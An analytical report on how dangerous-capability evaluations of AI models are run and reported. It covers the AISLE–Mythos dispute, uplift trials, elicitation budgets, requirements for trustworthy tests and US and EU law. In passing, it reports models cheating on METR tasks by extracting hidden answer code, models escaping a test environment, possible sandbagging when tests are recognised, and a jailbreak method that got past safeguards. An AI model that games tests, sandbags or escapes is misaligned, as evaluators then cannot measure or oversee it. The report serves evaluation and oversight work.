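The security company AISLE raised the most widely quoted objection. Its paper *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that the company took flaws from Anthropic's announcement, isolated the relevant code and showed it to small, cheap models. All eight models it tried detected the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had featured. Another small model worked out the main steps behind the old OpenBSD bug.

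This shows that small models can understand such flaws when shown them, but not that the models could have found them, because AISLE already knew where the flaws were, information Mythos did not have. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* adds that the small models received hints and descriptions of what to look for.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one contains a serious flaw. Telling a model which function is flawed gives it only log2(10,000), or about 13, bits of information, but reduces the search from 10,000 functions to one.

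Showing a model only the flawed function also hides false alarms. Suppose a small model always recognises the flawed function but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It would look perfect in this test, but on the whole program it would raise about 500 false alarms along with the true one, and someone would have to check them all. Even a model that called every piece of code unsafe would have detected the FreeBSD flaw every time. Testers can expose this problem by including sound code without telling the model which pieces are flawed.

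Pointing a model at particular code is not outside help if the system under test chose that code itself. Anthropic's harness also assigned each copy of Mythos one file to concentrate on, but Claude had ranked the files without knowing where the flaws were. AISLE could make the same claim for small models if software split the entire program into pieces, a small model examined every piece, and the company reported the total cost and all the false alarms.

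AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, replied in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* that critics were confusing this small experiment with the company's real product. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort says the product found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished searching it and that FreeBSD's security team confirmed them. This is better evidence that Mythos wasn't the only system able to find new flaws, but it doesn't show that the small models could do so alone. AISLE also sells a competing service. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes AISLE's test and another replication as challenges to Anthropic's claim of exclusivity, not to the model's overall performance.

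Epoch AI considers Mythos a clear advance in exploiting flaws but thinks earlier models were already very good at finding them. Mythos's advantage in finding flaws may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms, partly because it can often prove a flaw is real by exploiting it.

Human help is therefore ruled in for AISLE's experiment and practically ruled out for AISI's tests. Whether Anthropic's own searches had human help is unknown, because outsiders have only the company's description of them. Secret experts are an unlikely explanation, though, because Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used the model on its own code and judged the model as good as elite security researchers.

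### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures what people and an AI system achieve together, so disputes about which of them did the work matter less. The organisers randomly assign people to two groups, give one group the AI system, and set both groups the same task. If 30% of the people with AI succeed and 20% of the others do, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Random assignment spreads human skill roughly evenly between the groups, so any difference in their success rates must come from the AI or from chance.

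Anthropic's September report also uses the word "uplift", meaning "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". But its investigators studied only people who had used Claude, so they had to estimate what those people would have done without it. Klein's figure of ten people for the 2025 campaign is one such estimate. It may be accurate, but nobody tested it by giving a similar group of hackers the same targets without AI.

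Researchers can't run a trial in which people carry out real attacks, so they test safer tasks that need similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports one such randomised trial, run in a laboratory from June to August 2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks resembling the work needed to produce a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

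| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole series | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% (53 of 77) | 55.3% (42 of 76) | 0.059 |

The main result was that the models made no detectable difference to whether people finished the whole series. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have been a real help or a slight hindrance. People with models also seemed to get further through the intermediate steps.

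The main result does not prove that the models were harmless, because only nine people finished the whole series. By a rough calculation, the models could have done anything from cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters to almost tripling it. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling from 6.6%, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as it had.

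The trial shows that a model can do well on written biology tests without necessarily making beginners competent in the laboratory. A model can explain a procedure correctly to someone who then spills the sample or misreads the result. The trial counted such failures, which a written test would miss.

In an uplift trial, hidden help can make an AI look less useful than it is, whereas in most disputes about AI the concern is that it made the AI look more capable. This happens when people in the comparison group secretly use chatbots. If a quarter of them did so and benefited as much as the group given AI, the measured uplift would shrink by a quarter. Success rates alone aren't enough to tell whether anyone did this. Both groups also use their own skill, but the trial is designed to include that.

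The participants used models from mid-2025, which companies have since replaced several times. Newer models might detect more mistakes, give better advice when an experiment fails, or identify what went wrong from a photograph of the bench. But they can't supply practical skill, and if most people failed because they lacked it, better advice may change the results less than the progress on written tests suggests. Only another trial could settle this, and it would need a new comparison group as well as new models, because people and the internet search tools available to them have also changed since 2025.

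## What a trustworthy dangerous-capability evaluation needs

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can cause serious harm or help people cause it. An attacker can give the system hints, tools and repeated attempts, so a test without them can make the system look less dangerous than it is. Testers should give the system whatever help a realistic attacker could provide, and report what help they gave.

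### Three success rates and three attackers

Suppose a model completes a harmful task in 5% of attempts when it receives only the goal. It succeeds in 30% of attempts with a strong harness, and in 60% when a specialist also gives it hints.

The 5% success rate is for a novice who types in a request and accepts the first result, but a novice can try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average for each success, which is 20 at 5%, about 3.3 at 30% and 1.7 at 60%. At $100 an attempt, a success costs on average $2,000, $333 or $167 respectively. However, the novice can use a success only if they can recognise it. That is realistic for breaking into a computer, where the attacker can tell whether they got in, but much less so for laboratory work that only an expert can check.

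The 30% figure applies to a skilled group that can build its own harness. It will also apply to a novice once somebody publishes or sells that harness, so the 5% figure can go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

The 60% success rate applies to a state with its own specialists if the tester's hints were no better than theirs. A tester who knows the solution can give away more than any attacker could, as von Osten did with Hans, so the hints should come from an expert who hasn't seen it. A state also may not need the model much. If its specialists succeed 55% of the time on their own, the model adds five points, no more than it adds for a novice who would always fail without it. Measuring how much the model adds requires an uplift trial.

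If a developer published only the 5%, the figure would be accurate for unaided performance but would understate a skilled group's chances by a factor of six. But the hints shouldn't count if the concern is that the model might act on its own. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* therefore recommends that evaluators specify the context a test represents, such as typical, expert or malicious use.

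Developers seldom show that their tests match what attackers would do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 50% on this point because the developer had promised intensive elicitation without explaining why that would be enough. The developer concedes in its own framework that others "may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than it does.

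### How much the budget changes the result

An attacker can also spend more than the tester did. For *More compute, more capability*, UK AISI ran models at a range of token budgets. It estimated that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models have an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take a skilled human roughly two hours. With 50 million tokens, it estimated the same success rate on 14-hour tasks. Simon Willison's estimate for GPT-6 Astra implies a rate of about $50 per million tokens. At that rate, the larger budget would cost around $2,500 per task, which many criminal groups could afford.

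A fixed token budget hides the most worrying successes first because it cuts off the longest tasks. UK AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a person needs. No model completed the institute's 32-step simulated network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low budget makes progress look slower than it is.

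If a model's score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On a set of health questions, however, UK AISI found that every model levelled off within its usual budget, probably because extra work helps most when an agent can check its own answers.

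### When elicitation inflates a score

Elicitation can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model's true success rate is 30% with every prompt. Chance alone typically moves each result by about 4.6 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 prompts will score about 39% on average through luck, and a tester who reports only that score will overstate the model's ability.

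The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, recommends three separate sets in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Evaluators explore with two to five questions, tune the setup on 70% to 80% of the questions, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. The guide calls failing to separate the sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

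Cheating by the model is harder to correct for. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR was estimating the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating:

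| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Counting every cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. Leaving the cheats out removes several of the long tasks that matter most. The best solution would be to close the loophole and rerun those tasks. In a test of hacking ability, the cheating is also informative, because a model that finds and exploits a flaw in the test software may be able to do the same elsewhere.

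METR considered none of its three figures robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, relying on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other scores OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on the developer's own evidence.

### Seven requirements

The disputes over milestone claims suggest seven requirements for a safety test:

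| Requirement | A case that shows the need |
|---|---|
| The examiner runs the test | At the 2025 Olympiad, nobody outside the companies could verify the conditions |
| Complete transcripts, stored out of the model's reach | Investigators found altered transcripts after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment |
| A count of every attempt | ARC didn't say how many runs it made in the GPT-4 CAPTCHA test |
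| Several harnesses | GPT-6 Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another |
| Sealed tasks | OpenAI had many of the FrontierMath solutions |
| A log of human interventions | A researcher rewrote part of GPT-4's plan during the CAPTCHA test |
| Retests of the released version | Meta's tested version of Llama 4 ranked second, and the released one 32nd |

First Proof's second batch met most of these requirements in mathematics. Published safety tests meet some of them, and have improved since 2025.

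Outside examiners now run many tests, often with better access than the public gets. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company gave cybersecurity and biology testers versions of its models with and without safeguards. Testing without safeguards matters because an attacker may find a way past them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final version, a version without guardrails, and access to the model's raw reasoning.

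Reporting standards now cover attempts and harnesses fairly well. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests, after consultation with 23 experts. Reports should include the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, and which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. The checklist covers the quality of the report, so a developer could score well while describing a weak test.

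OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) adds that reports should give the number of retries and, where possible, the expected cost of a success. It says that a test of how much a model can do needs the strongest credible harness, while a comparison of models needs the same harness or set of harnesses for all of them. OpenAI wants outsiders who test its models to include at least one run in Codex. This is a reasonable minimum, since ordinary users have Codex too, but a capable attacker may build a better harness.

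The International Network recommends keeping every input, output and interaction with the test environment, as well as the records of any model that graded the answers. It also advises recording the settings that evaluators tried and discarded. An auditor can check these records later, but readers of a published score usually can't see them. The guide suggests keeping questions or answers private to limit contamination, but this is a weaker safeguard than writing new tasks for each test.

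Human interventions get the least attention. Neither the summary checklist by McCaslin and colleagues nor OpenAI's list of details to report has an entry for them. The omission is understandable for an automated multiple-choice test, but the log of a long agent run should record who intervened, what they knew and exactly what they typed, so that readers can judge whether an attacker could have done the same.

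Retesting is also inconsistent. AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos after testing the first, but neither of those two standards sets a schedule for retesting a model after its release. A better harness can make an old model more dangerous, so a retest is useful even if the developer has changed nothing.

These improvements haven't yet made the risk clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that evaluators report chemical and biological results in varying detail or withhold them. It also found that it is unclear whether the tests underestimate or overestimate risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests generally could not yet rule out a given harmful ability.

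### Objections to these requirements

Outside testers need to see some of a company's legitimate secrets, so OpenAI's contract terms require testers to submit their publications for written approval. METR reports that OpenAI didn't use its review of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation to change any conclusions, but could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

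METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used a better arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models but had no right to approve the public report. They could still redact non-public information about themselves, or withdraw silently before approving any of that information for publication. Silent withdrawals create a selection effect, because readers see only the companies that stayed. The examiner could prevent that effect by naming the participants before testing starts. The contract could also let a company remove secrets but not conclusions, and require the examiner to mark every cut.

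Some details would be dangerous to publish, including test questions and successful elicitation methods. McCaslin and colleagues propose giving these details to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then adds a statement to the public report. Readers have to trust that body, but they no longer have to rely on the developer alone. The developer can also publish a hash of the withheld material.

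Thorough testing is expensive, and the International Network leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize. A sensible approach is to start with small budgets and spend more on the tasks where success would be most dangerous and the score is still rising. UK AISI is also trying to predict large-budget results from cheaper runs. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund. This would make evaluators less dependent on the company they are testing, as long as the companies don't choose who gets the money.

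Outsiders may draw out less of a model's ability than its developer can. This justifies involving the developer's engineers before the test, but not letting them run it. They can supply a harness and advice, as OpenAI now does, while the examiner tries other harnesses and reports every score. Outsiders can also do well on their own. AISI's specialists found a single method that got GPT-5.5 to produce prohibited content for all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had given them, and built a harness to apply it automatically.

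Some experiments need resources that only a developer has. Before releasing its downloadable gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what an attacker could achieve. According to OpenAI, outsiders reviewed the methods and results, and their advice changed the final procedure. Such a review can find flaws in an experiment's design, but it protects much less against missing or altered records than an independent run does.

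A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The main worry for a capability test is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The safety group Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause its developers to remove abilities or block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still answered almost every question correctly, but showed clear signs of suspecting a test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples.

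Its successor mentioned such suspicions far less often, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The newer model may have noticed tests less often, or noticed them without saying so. Examiners can make tests more like ordinary work, read the model's reasoning and compare its behaviour with records of real use, but none of these methods can rule out sandbagging. Because sandbagging only lowers scores, it makes reassuring results less certain but doesn't undermine a result in which a model completes a dangerous task without cheating.

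Outsiders cannot rerun a test on a model that the developer does not share. METR's access to internal models at four companies shows that the obstacle is contractual, not technical. A developer could let an examiner test each such model before staff use it widely, and keep an unchanged copy in case the results are disputed later. If the model must stay on the company's premises for security reasons, the examiner can work there.

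### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires disclosure but no particular test. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent, if any, to which outside evaluators took part.

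The developer may redact secrets and hazardous details, but must describe and justify the cuts where possible and keep the full text for five years. For models that only its own staff use, it sends the state's emergency office a summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

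Human help affects which harms the law counts. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. This covers a model that gives expert-level help with making a chemical or biological weapon, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On a plain reading, an attack like the 2025 espionage campaign through Claude would not count, however much damage it did, because people approved the main steps. A developer could therefore focus its cyber assessments on unaided performance, even though a model with a skilled operator may be more dangerous.

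An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly, but the final law doesn't. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without such checks, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly blatant cases.

The first public allegation that a company had violated California's new AI safety law led to a dispute over a model's capabilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that indirect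 tests and its own experts had found that the model couldn't. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The law doesn't say how strong such evidence must be.

New York has a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a model. Amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

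Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent audits. Large developers must commission one every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of the bill that predates the signed law, gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents.

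But the Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to run the model or judge whether the tests were hard enough. A developer that commits to only one weak test in its framework could pass the audit by running that test as described.

Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and those that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code addresses the quality of tests much more directly than the American laws do. The International Network notes that model evaluations under the code must be reproducible and have both internal and external validity, meaning that the results are sound and also hold outside the test. Developers are also expected to match the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage and, with some exceptions, to use qualified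 independent evaluators. The code thus includes the main principle missing from the American laws.

None of the three state laws requires an examiner to run the tests, or requires developers to use sealed tasks and several harnesses, count attempts, keep full transcripts or log human interventions. They come closest on retests, because they require a new report for a substantially modified model, but not for an unchanged model with a better harness. A developer can write all seven requirements into its own framework. State law would then oblige it to follow them, and from 2028 in Illinois, an auditor would have to check that it had.
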